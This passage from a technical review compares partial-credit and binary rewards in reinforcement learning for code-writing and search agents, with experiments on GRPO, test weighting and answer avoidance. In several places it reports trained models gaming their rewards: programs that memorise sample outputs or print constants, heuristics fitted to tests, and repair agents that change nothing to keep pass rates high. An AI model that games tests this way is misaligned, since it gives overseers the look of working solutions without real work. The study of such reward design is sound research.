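2. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, write solutions to each problem, and kept the 392 problems for which it produced a program y* that passed every test.
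3. They computed the GRPO advantages of the 16 wrong programs from their pass rates and applied one small update, with step size η:

θ′ = θ + η × sum over the group of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

4. They compared the log-probability of the correct program before and after:

Δ = log π(y* | x) under θ′ − log π(y* | x) under θ

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. With partial credit, the values clustered tightly around zero. Under the binary reward, Δ is exactly zero because every advantage in an all-wrong group is zero. Partial credit therefore did hardly better than no update in the groups where it was meant to help.

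As a check, they added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, gave it a reward of 1 and repeated the measurement. The original correct program became noticeably more likely under both rewards, so the probe can detect a useful update. But this is an easy check, because the added program does the same thing as the one whose probability they measured. The probe also measures only one correct solution after one update, so it could miss an update that favours a different solution or helps only after many steps.

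They then applied the update for one wrong program at a time, in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely. These effects largely cancelled when added together. In the theory of mediocre outputs, this corresponds to a group in which some wrong outputs have positive similarity to the best one and others have negative similarity.

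### Unproductive programs with high scores

To see why the updates conflicted, Li, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each wrong program with the correct one and label the error. They called a program fixable if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small patch. They called it unproductive if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow.

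Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both unproductive and fixable programs. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage, so the update reinforced the unproductive program and discouraged the fixable one.

One of their examples asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied the whole grid into one huge integer and divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program in the group was closer to the correct approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. With the pass rate as the reward, the brute-force program got the higher advantage. A model that learns this method will keep scoring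 well on small grids but will have to abandon it to solve the problem.

All these labels are one model's judgements. Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis seven more times, with different instructions and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of groups in which an unproductive program scored highest stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with conflicting advantages varied more, from 21.5% to 41.9%, all below the original 57.4%, which is probably too high.

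Even by the more stable figure, the pass rate is somewhat useful as a guide. In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best fixable program scored at least as well as the best unproductive one. Conflicting advantages are also likely in a group of 16 because they require only one pair of programs, and even a score that was right on average would produce many such pairs.

### When many tests check the same thing

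The pass rate depends on how many tests a problem's author happened to write for each behaviour. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine easy tests, which they define as those that more than 80% of a model's programs pass. Before training Qwen3-8B, they found that for 53% of the problems in the TACO dataset, over 90% of the tests were easy. They also found that training with the plain pass rate gave worse final results than training with a binary reward on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

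Writing the advantage test by test shows where the bias comes from. Let K be the number of tests, let p be 1 if a program passes a given test and 0 if it fails, and let ρ be the share of the group that passes that test. Before any division by the standard deviation:

A = (1/K) × sum over tests of (p − ρ)

Tests that every program passes raise all the programs' rewards equally, so they cannot favour one program over another, however many there are. The harm comes from tests that most, but not all, programs pass. Suppose 40 of a problem's 50 tests use small inputs, and one careless mistake makes a program fail all 40. That program loses 0.8 in reward, while a program that passes the hardest test gains only 0.02 for it.

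Wang and colleagues give a test less weight when many other tests have a similar pass rate and more weight when few programs pass it, and they add a separate reward for passing every test. They report pass@1 gains of up to 8.83 points over their baselines, which included binary rewards.

The problem is worse for agents that repair existing software. Most of the tests check that the agent hasn't broken anything and already pass before it starts, so an agent that changes nothing gets a high pass rate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on such repairs with eight attempts per issue. With the plain pass rate as the reward, the model's validation score fell below the untrained model's and stayed there for 30 updates, and then they stopped the run.

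Part of the explanation is that when Xu and colleagues scored a set of patches by pass rate, the average loss for a patch that did net damage was 3.71 times the average gain for one that made net progress. Near the end of the failed run, training was mostly reinforcing patches that left the pass rate unchanged, which received 58.3% of the total positive advantage.

Their own reward, CodeLift, estimates which tests measure the same behaviour. It merges tests into a set when each patch either passes all of them or fails all of them. A set gets more weight when more of the distinct kinds of patch fail it, and no weight if every patch passes it. They illustrate this with two patches for pandas, a Python data library. The task was to add deprecation warnings to three classes and hide those classes from a module without breaking an existing function.

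| Behaviour | Tests | CodeLift weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear | 3 | 0.375 | passes | fails |
| Classes are hidden | 1 | 0.375 | fails | passes |
| Existing function works | 1 | 0.250 | fails | passes |
| Other tests | 4 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Pass rate | | | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| CodeLift score | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Patch A gets one behaviour right and patch B gets two, but A has the higher pass rate because the warnings have three tests.

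The next table gives pass@1 on two benchmarks for repairing real software. The harmonic-mean reward combines two pass rates, one for tests that the repair should fix and one for tests that it should not break. Like F1, this reward is zero if either part is zero, so an agent that changes nothing gets a reward of zero.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro, Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.00 | 12.17 |
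| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Weights adapted from Wang and colleagues | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift weights | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift weights and intermediate credit | 38.30 | 20.16 |

Avoiding the collapse was fairly easy, but on the first benchmark it only made partial credit as good as the binary reward. CodeLift's weights alone added 1.2 points there. Most of its lead came from also giving the agent credit for good intermediate versions of a patch that it later spoils (the last row). On the second benchmark, the weights accounted for nearly all of the gain. Xu and colleagues trained each version once, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

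### Experiments that favour partial credit

The strongest result for partial credit comes from *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-2507, a newer version of one of the models in Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison, to solve contest problems and to improve its own earlier solutions. They ran the tests in a fixed order and based the graded rewards on the share of tests a program passed before its first failure. The linear reward equals that share, and the other equals its square.

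| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

A gain of 4 to 6 points over the binary reward is large, and it conflicts with the 2.2-point loss for Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that the model learned very little from the binary reward in this experiment, improving by only 0.15 points on the second benchmark. Partial credit helps more when the model would otherwise learn almost nothing. About half of the training prompts included an earlier attempt by the model, usually a failed one, which may have made fully correct programs rare.

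Squaring the scores changes the relative gaps between them, so GRPO does not cancel it as it would an added constant or a multiplier. If four wrong programs score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. After squaring, they are +1.57, +0.14, −0.71 and −1.00, so nearly all of the reinforcement goes to the program that got furthest. Fu and colleagues argue that this discourages the model from settling for passing only the early tests.

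Partial credit also helps when some tests are wrong. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a program a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one-tenth of its pass rate otherwise. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on tests that a language model had written. They found on inspection that about 10% of the tests left after filtering were still invalid.

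| Tests used in training | Binary (%) | Graded (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 65.41 | 66.30 | +0.89 |
| New tests, filtered | 67.84 | 68.39 | +0.55 |
| New tests, validity filter removed | 66.02 | 67.21 | +1.19 |

The gains in LiveCodeBench score are small, but the largest is where the tests are least reliable. With a binary reward, one invalid test can deny credit to every correct program for a problem. With a graded reward, a correct program that fails only the invalid test will usually still have the highest score in its group. *X-Coder* (2026) makes the same argument for the pass rate and estimates that 5.27% of its tests have wrong labels. If such errors were independent, about two-thirds of problems with 20 tests would have at least one. LeetCodeDataset's tests had been checked against known solutions, so Li, Liu and colleagues probably had less of this noise.

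Zhang and colleagues found that varying the one-tenth multiplier between 0.05 and 0.20 hardly changed the results, which is roughly what to expect if GRPO cancels the multiplier in groups with no correct program. Setting the multiplier to zero made the model clearly worse.

None of these results rules out shortcuts. *X-Coder* examined 700 programs from its pass-rate-trained model and found 56 that contained memorised sample inputs and outputs and four that printed a constant or some other trivial guess. All but one of these 60 failed every hidden test, so the shortcuts did not inflate the model's benchmark score. Without a similar count for a model trained on a binary reward, it isn't clear that the pass-rate reward caused them.

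### Credit for running at all

Some designers go further and reward programs that pass no tests. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, observed that about a quarter of failed programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often because the model had left out the final print statement. They scored programs in stages:

| Furthest stage reached | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
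| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

A one-line program that prints "hello" scores 0.6. A program with the right algorithm but no print statement scores 0.4, so in a group containing only these two, training would reinforce "hello". This score makes up 60% of the full reward, and a check for insecure code makes up the other 40%. The one-line program gets full marks on that check, which raises its total to 0.76.

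There is very little evidence that this works. Sijwali and Saha tested four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts each. The best PPO version wrote valid Python for 60% of prompts, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one prompt. The other two PPO versions wrote valid Python for 15% and 25% of prompts. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that they did not run PPO with a binary reward for comparison. The average rewards they report, 0.40 and 0.41, are also too low to match the staged formula, which would give an average of at least 0.45 to a model that writes valid programs 45% of the time and never writes insecure code.

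### Credit for resembling the right patch

Running the tests of a large software project is slow, and many projects are hard to set up at all. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided execution by comparing the model's patch with the one that the project's developers accepted. A badly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned a similarity score from Python's SequenceMatcher, which finds stretches of text that appear in both patches in the same order:

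similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

This similarity score has the same form as F1, with characters in place of words, and it can also give wrong answers high scores. If the correct line is "return n <= limit" and the model writes "return n < limit", the score is 0.97, even though the missing character may be the whole bug.

Wei and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 updates. Given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, while a version trained on worked examples fixed 29.6%. The untrained model fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format.

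They also trained a version with a discrete reward, which gave 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. Both versions learned the format, but the continuous reward produced better repairs. The average discrete reward was still about zero at the end of training, since there are many ways to write a correct patch and the model almost never reproduced the developers' version. This is good evidence that partial credit beats a binary reward that almost no answer can earn, but weak evidence about how it compares with a binary reward based on tests, which would accept any patch that works.

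Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage correct solutions that look different from the developers'. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supports this concern. It compared two similarity scores for training models to repair code, one based on the text of the patch and one based on a language model's judgment of its meaning. The meaning-based score produced better repairs. Text-similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable for training, and adjusting the reward to account for this improved the results. The same adjustment did not help with the meaning-based score, which remained informative even for patches it rated as quite different from the correct one.

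## Exact match against F1 in trained search agents

Three research groups have each trained nearly identical search agents on exact match and on F1. Two got better results with F1 and one with exact match. In at least two of the comparisons, the weaker agent's main problem was that it often gave no answer, whereas partial credit might be expected to teach an agent wrong answers.

### The task

The agents answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When the model writes a query between two tags, the program pauses generation, runs the search and adds the best few passages to the model's context. The model can then search again or write its answer, usually a few words, between another pair of tags. Exact match and F1 are computed only on that answer. The training update excludes the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them.

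Some questions are single-hop and need only one search, while multi-hop questions require the agent to find one fact before it can look for the next. Song and colleagues give the example of who was US president in the year Citibank was founded. The agent has to find the year, 1812, before it can look up the president, James Madison. The usual benchmarks are Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA for single-hop questions, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle for multi-hop ones.

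### Three comparisons

Reinforce++, in the first column, resembles GRPO in having no value network.

| | Song and colleagues | *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Training questions | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
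| Random seeds | not reported | not reported | 3 |
| Benchmarks averaged | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Exact match after training on exact match (%) | 36.3 | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| Exact match after training on F1 (%) | 53.0 | 39.1 | 30.5 |

The gap of nearly 17 points in the first column is by far the largest, but it comes almost entirely from two benchmarks. These are the exact-match scores on each:

| Training reward | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | Bamboogle (%) |
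|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Cover exact match | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 |
| F1 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. Strictness alone doesn't explain why the agent trained with exact match did well on HotpotQA and badly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, since it trained on both datasets. Partial credit doesn't seem to explain why the F1 agent did better either, because the agent trained with cover exact match, a binary reward, did almost as well.

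The exact-match run probably had a more specific problem. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its F1 was 30.0%, only one point above its exact match score, so the answers that failed to match exactly had an average F1 of about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for the F1-trained agent. The exact-match agent produced almost no near misses, as one would expect if it often gave no answer or the wrong kind of answer, such as "yes" to a question about a person.

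The comparison also changed the scale of the reward. Exact match and cover exact match gave a reward of +1 or −1, while F1 gave between 0 and 1, and a badly formatted output lost 2 points. If that penalty was the same in every run, it was twice the difference between a right and a wrong answer under F1 but equal to the difference under exact match, so the exact-match agent had relatively less incentive to learn the format.

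*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* found the opposite ordering and repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. The last row adds the penalties described below.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match (%) | 7B, F1 (%) | 3B, exact match (%) | 3B, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

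Training on F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when the results were measured by F1. But on the smaller model, agents trained with the two plain rewards scored less than a point apart. On the larger model, the F1-trained agent scored 5.9 points lower than the exact-match agent on Natural Questions and 3.2 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The slightly longer answers that F1 training produced can't explain much of the gap in scores, though the paper treats them as one cause. Extra words that turn an exact answer into a near miss would lower exact match much more than F1, but the agent scored lower by about the same amount on both.

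### Answer avoidance

The paper's main explanation for the F1 agent's poor results is what it calls answer avoidance. At several points in training, the overall score fell sharply as the agent stopped answering many questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly steady. The same thing happened with the 3B model.

The researchers argue that a missing answer earns the same zero as a wrong one, so the policy settles into giving no answer and avoids the effort of complex reasoning. Their remedy was to subtract a small amount for each omission:

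reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

With these penalties, training was stable and the 7B model's average exact match score rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the score of the agent trained on exact match.

The remedy worked, but the explanation doesn't account for why the exact-match agent trained stably with the same prompt and algorithm, since exact match also gives zero to both wrong and missing answers. If anything, the exact-match agent should have collapsed first. F1 is never lower than exact match for the same answer, so the expected reward for answering is at least as high under F1, while the reward for not answering is zero under both. Suppose an agent is exactly right 20% of the time, scores 0.5 on another 30% of its answers, and scores zero on the rest. Its average reward for answering is then 0.20 under exact match and 0.35 under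 F1. The reward also includes no penalty for effort that the agent could avoid by not answering.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) provides direct evidence that giving zero to both wrong answers and abstentions pushes an agent toward answering. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on exact match with a prompt that allowed it to abstain, and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had removed from the corpus. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but within 100 steps this fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the seed. They point out that any guess with some chance of matching has a higher expected reward than an abstention, which earns zero.

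They produced the opposite behaviour by penalising wrong answers by 0.1 while still giving zero for abstaining on an answerable question. Under ordinary GRPO, the agent soon abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions. The penalty was small, but dividing by the standard deviation removed its scale, as it does for small amounts of partial credit. Failing to write an answer isn't quite the same as choosing to abstain, but the incentives are the same, and the F1 reward in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* had no penalty for wrong answers.

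The paper's own appendix suggests that the failure isn't specific to F1. Another of its agents, trained on exact match with a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, also collapsed, and the researchers describe the result as answer avoidance too. In the example they print, the question is when the first Curious George book came out. The agent finds a passage that gives 1941 and then writes "1941" between reasoning tags again and again without ever moving it to the answer tags. (The dataset's gold answer is 1939, so the agent would have scored zero anyway.)

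This looks more like a loss of control over the format than a learned preference for not answering. In the 10 steps before that collapse, rollouts with more reasoning tags tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in stable training). The agent may have learned to add tags because they happened to accompany good answers. This could plausibly cause a collapse, but it depends on the prompt, and the F1 agent used a different prompt.

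Search agents also collapse in other ways:

- Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained agents with GRPO on F1, with a reward of zero for any badly formatted output. Their standard Qwen2.5-7B run collapsed at step 58 of 205, and the outputs turned into garbled text. They blame a long excess of negative over positive advantages.
- Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that GRPO can lower the probability of correct rollouts while the reward is still rising. Wrong rollouts often begin with the same good search as correct ones, so penalising them also makes the correct ones less likely.
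- An agent in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), trained on final-answer rewards, stopped searching. The share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100% between steps 300 and 400, even as the share with a final answer rose to 99.3%. Exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

The first two accounts concern GRPO, and Deng and colleagues describe PPO as comparatively stable, so neither account directly explains why a PPO agent collapsed under F1. Still, they make it less likely that F1 alone caused the collapse. In the third case, a penalty for missing answers would have had no effect, so a designer might want to penalise missing searches separately.

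The penalties for missing answers helped mainly by giving the agent a reason to keep answering hard questions. When its answers to a question always score zero, F1 alone gives it no such reason, and the penalty is the entire difference in reward between answering and not answering. When its answers average 0.47, the penalty only raises that difference from 0.47 to 0.57. Under exact match, the agent's answers always score zero on even more questions.

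The experiment doesn't test the two penalties separately or combine them with exact match. F1 with penalties beat plain exact match by 0.7 points, but that lead could come from the penalties alone.

### Exact match on a small model

Jayadas and colleagues varied only the reward and the seed. They compared exact match, plain F1, and F1 with the floor from *ReSearch* (2025), which gives 0.1 to a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the gold answer. Each agent trained on MuSiQue for 180 to 312 steps, depending on the seed. To compare runs of equal length, they took the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of each. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

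| Training reward | Seed 42 (%) | Seed 43 (%) | Seed 44 (%) | Mean (%) | Mean, full runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 |
| F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 |

Exact match came last on all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the probability that a particular reward would come last every time is (1/3)³, or about 0.037. That figure assumes the researchers had singled out exact match beforehand. They had chosen it as the reward to test, but hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose. The probability that any one of the three rewards would come last on all three seeds is 0.111, so the result is weak evidence by the usual standards. The rewards ranked in the same order on F1 and cover exact match, but this adds little because those measures score the same answers.

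Each reported score comes from the best of many checkpoints, chosen using the same questions on which the score was measured. This inflates every result and can hide temporary collapses. Exact match fell sharply in one plain-F1 run between steps 130 and 190, but the table gives that run's score from an earlier checkpoint. Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap on seed 44 clearly larger than the selection effect.

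That gap also shrank with more training. By step 310, the exact-match agent on seed 44 had improved from 24.9% to 31.8%, while the F1 agent reached 35.2%. Exact-match training may simply be slow to start. The results support using F1 to get more from a short training run on a small model, but they are weaker evidence about how the two rewards would compare after long runs.

#### Too little spread within groups

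Jayadas and colleagues propose that the cause is silent groups, which should be more common under exact match than under F1. They didn't log how much rewards varied within groups, so they couldn't test this directly, but their accuracy figures give a lower bound on the share of silent groups under exact match. At the start of training on seed 44, about 4.5–4.8% of rollouts matched exactly. If every question had the same success rate, about 78% of groups of five would contain no match. At about 22%, the highest rate any agent on that seed reached in training, 29% of groups would still contain no match. Differences in difficulty between questions push both figures up.

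The exact-match runs also had the smallest gradients on every seed, so their updates were weaker, and none of the nine runs diverged. Both results fit this account. A larger group might therefore help as much as a graded reward, as it did for Nie and colleagues in arithmetic. The runs all used groups of five, so they can't rule this out.

#### Agents that never finished

The exact-match agents were not worse at answering the questions they finished. On the four multi-hop benchmarks, pooled over the three seeds, they failed to give a usable answer much more often:

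| Training reward | No usable answer (%) | Exact match among completed two-search rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8 | 38.6 |
| F1 | 12.7 | 37.8 |
| F1 with floor | 5.0 | 34.1 |

The second column compares the agents on different questions, because each agent finished a different set. An agent that leaves hard questions unfinished will look more accurate on the rest. But the difference in completion is large enough to account for most of the gap between the agents trained with exact match and those trained with plain F1. The F1 agents completed about 13% more rollouts, and their average exact match in the main comparison was also about 13% higher.

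The reason is probably the limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout. Before training, 62–68% of rollouts hit this limit, and nearly all of those ended without an answer. F1 gives some reward for a partly matching answer, so the agent gains by finishing in time, whereas exact match gives no reward for the same answer. By the end of training, the F1 agents hit the limit in about 1% of rollouts, while the exact-match agents still did so in 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6%, depending on the seed. On seed 44, searches per question also fell from 6.6 to 3.4 under F1, but only from 6.5 to 6.2 under exact match.

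*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* explains the failure of F1 by the fact that wrong and missing answers both earn zero. Jayadas and colleagues use the same fact to explain why exact match fails. Their explanation is more convincing, because exact match gives zero to more answers than F1 does.

### The format floor

The 0.1 floor is close to the penalty for missing answers. Both make a wrong answer worth 0.1 more than none, as these rewards for an agent that has searched show:

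| Outcome | F1 | F1 with penalties | F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well-formatted answer with no shared words | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Plain F1 had led the 7B and 3B models to avoid answering, and the penalties raised their exact match by 3.8 and 3.3 points, respectively. The 0.8B model had not developed this problem under plain F1, and the floor added about 0.2 points. A small incentive to answer seems worth including to guard against answer avoidance, but it does little for accuracy when training is already stable.

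It can also make training look better than it is. On seed 44, the agent with the floor had the highest peak reward and the lowest peak rate of exact matches:

| Training reward | Highest reward in training | Highest exact-match rate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6 |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9 |
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, but the reward still rose. Part of the increase came from rewarding wrong answers in the right format. On seed 42, the reward floor raised the share of test questions with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%, while exact match rose by only 0.9 points.

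When no answer in a group shares a word with the gold answer, the 0.1 floor for well-formatted rollouts is as strong an incentive as a floor of 1 would be, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The incentive disappears once every rollout in the group is well formatted.

### Why the studies disagree

Jayadas and colleagues point out that neither model size nor the format floor explains the disagreement. F1 beat exact match at both 0.8 and 7 billion parameters, and plain F1 also beat it on the 0.8B model. They conclude that nobody yet knows what triggers answer avoidance.

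A more likely factor is how much the agent had to learn about finishing. The 0.8B model initially gave no valid answer in 72–75% of rollouts, so a reward that encouraged finishing had a large early advantage. The PPO agents were prompted to answer directly, without detailed explanations, so F1 probably had less to add. Song and colleagues first rewarded searching and correct formatting in a separate training stage, then penalised bad formatting heavily. This may have kept their F1 agent from avoiding answers, though exact match still produced poor results.

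The difficulty of the training questions supports the same conclusion. MuSiQue is the hardest of the usual multi-hop sets, and exact matches were rare on it. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are easier, so a 7B model would have found exact answers more often and needed partial credit less. PPO also doesn't compare answers within groups, so it can't lose its training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. The PPO run was also longer, with about 307,000 rollouts over 600 steps, compared with about 58,000 in the first 180 steps on the small model. This left more time for the model trained on exact match to catch up and for the one trained on F1 to collapse.

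Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. Among the small agents trained on plain F1, the best and worst seeds were 3.5 points apart. Exact match led by 3.1 points on the PPO-trained 7B model, but each reward appears to have been run only once. The seed may also affect whether a run collapses.

None of the three studies measured how often training reinforced wrong answers. Song and colleagues tracked reward, response length and the number of searches. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* added answer rates, and Jayadas and colleagues added gradients and exact-match rates. In their seed 44 run, the average F1 reward at the start of training was 0.072. Exact matches can account for at most 0.048 of that, so at least a third of the reward went to inexact answers. Some of those answers were correct but worded differently, and an answer that earns partial credit can still have a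 negative advantage.

Wu and colleagues came closer, because they examined the signs of advantages. But they were looking for good steps that training had penalised, and found that about 44% of the penalised search steps in their 7B agent were probably useful. Their data would need a separate check of correctness to show the opposite error, because they counted a group's highest-scoring answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.7, and a four-word answer with one wrong word scores 0.75.

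## Thresholds, gates, penalties and better correctness checks

A designer can try to stop partial credit from reinforcing wrong answers by changing the reward. Thresholds, gates and penalties take only a few lines of code, but most of them work only as well as the program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Word overlap does that poorly. A designer can also replace the overlap score with a better check, usually a language model, though that also makes mistakes.

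### Cutting off low scores

A threshold removes the credit from every answer that scores below a cutoff. One version keeps the remaining scores, and another raises them all to 1, which turns F1 into a binary reward.

With a cutoff of 0.6, the wrong date "15 March 1879" passes with a score of 0.67, and the correct "3/14/1879" fails with a score of 0. Changing the cutoff can't fix this because any cutoff low enough to accept the correct date also accepts the wrong one.

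The threshold can even cause training to reinforce a wrong answer more strongly. The table gives the GRPO advantage of "15 March 1879" in two groups of four. The all-wrong group also contains "March 1880", "1955" and "1921". In the mixed group, the right answer "14 March 1879" replaces "1921".

| Reward | All-wrong group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +1.41 | +0.41 |
| F1, with scores below 0.6 set to 0 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
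| 1 for scores of at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | +1.00 |

"March 1880" loses its 0.40, which lowers the group's mean and leaves the other wrong date further above the mean. In the last row, the wrong date gets the same advantage as the right one.

A single cutoff also treats short and long answers differently, because a g-word answer with one wrong word scores (g − 1)/g. The next table shows which answers pass a cutoff of 0.6.

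| Words in gold answer | Wrong words allowed in an answer of the same length | Extra words allowed in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 13 |

A single F1 cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6 rejects "It is Vienna" when the gold answer is "Vienna", but accepts a ten-word answer with four wrong words when the gold answer is also ten words long. A designer could instead set the cutoff for each question just above (g − 1)/g, where g is the number of words in the gold answer. This would reject every answer of the right length that has a wrong word, but it would still accept an answer that leaves out one word, such as "guilty" for "not guilty".

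The binary version also changes which answers get an unsure model the most reward. Under plain F1, naming two cities scores higher on average than naming one only if the second is more than half as likely to be right as the first. With a binary cutoff of 0.6, "Vienna Graz" gets the full reward whenever either city is right, so the pair never does worse than the single name. "March 1879" scores 0.80 under F1 but 1 after the cutoff, so adding the correct day doesn't raise the reward.

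Experiments outside question answering show how much the lost ordering can matter. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to draw a box around an object in an image, scored from 0 to 1 by how much the box overlaps the true one. One model received a reward of 1 for an overlap of at least 0.5, another for at least 0.75, and a third received the full score as its reward. All three reached an overlap of 0.5 on about 78% of images, but the model trained with the 0.5 cutoff reached 0.75 on only 30%, compared with about 63% for the other two. At 0.9, the shares were 2% for the 0.5 cutoff, 24% for the 0.75 cutoff and 39% for the full score. A box with more overlap is a better box, whereas an answer with an F1 of 0.9 may be just as wrong as one with 0.5, so a cutoff on F1 discards less useful information.

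If the cutoff is too high, the model rarely gets a reward. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports a task in which Qwen2.5-7B had to estimate a set of preferences and received a reward of 1 if its estimate was similar enough to the truth. Raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 reduced the final score from 55.33 to 4.33. Part of that drop may come from stricter scoring, if each run was scored with its own cutoff. With a cutoff below 0.80, almost every estimate received the reward, so the reward no longer separated good estimates from poor ones.

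### The cutoff as a noisy checker

F1 with a binary cutoff is a correctness checker that makes mistakes, and two rates describe it. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer therefore earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, a difference of:

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

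Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified model of GRPO and find that wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. If J is positive, errors in the reward only slow the improvement. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of J. Even with a positive J, the errors lowered the model's score in a run of limited length. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

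By this measure, F1 with a cutoff looks usable on average. In Bulian and colleagues' ratings, a cutoff of 0.5 matched people's judgments on 76% of answers. If the mistakes were equally common among right and wrong answers, both error rates would be 24% and J would be 0.52. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and J can be negative on one question even if it is positive on average. If a model answers the Einstein question only with "3/14/1879" and "15 March 1879", a cutoff of 0.6 rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so J is −1.

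The most reassuring experiments use errors that change at random during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three tests each, using the pass rate as the reward and inverting some of the test results. Inverting every result for 20% of groups lowered a clean validation reward of 0.890 by less than 1 point, although the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

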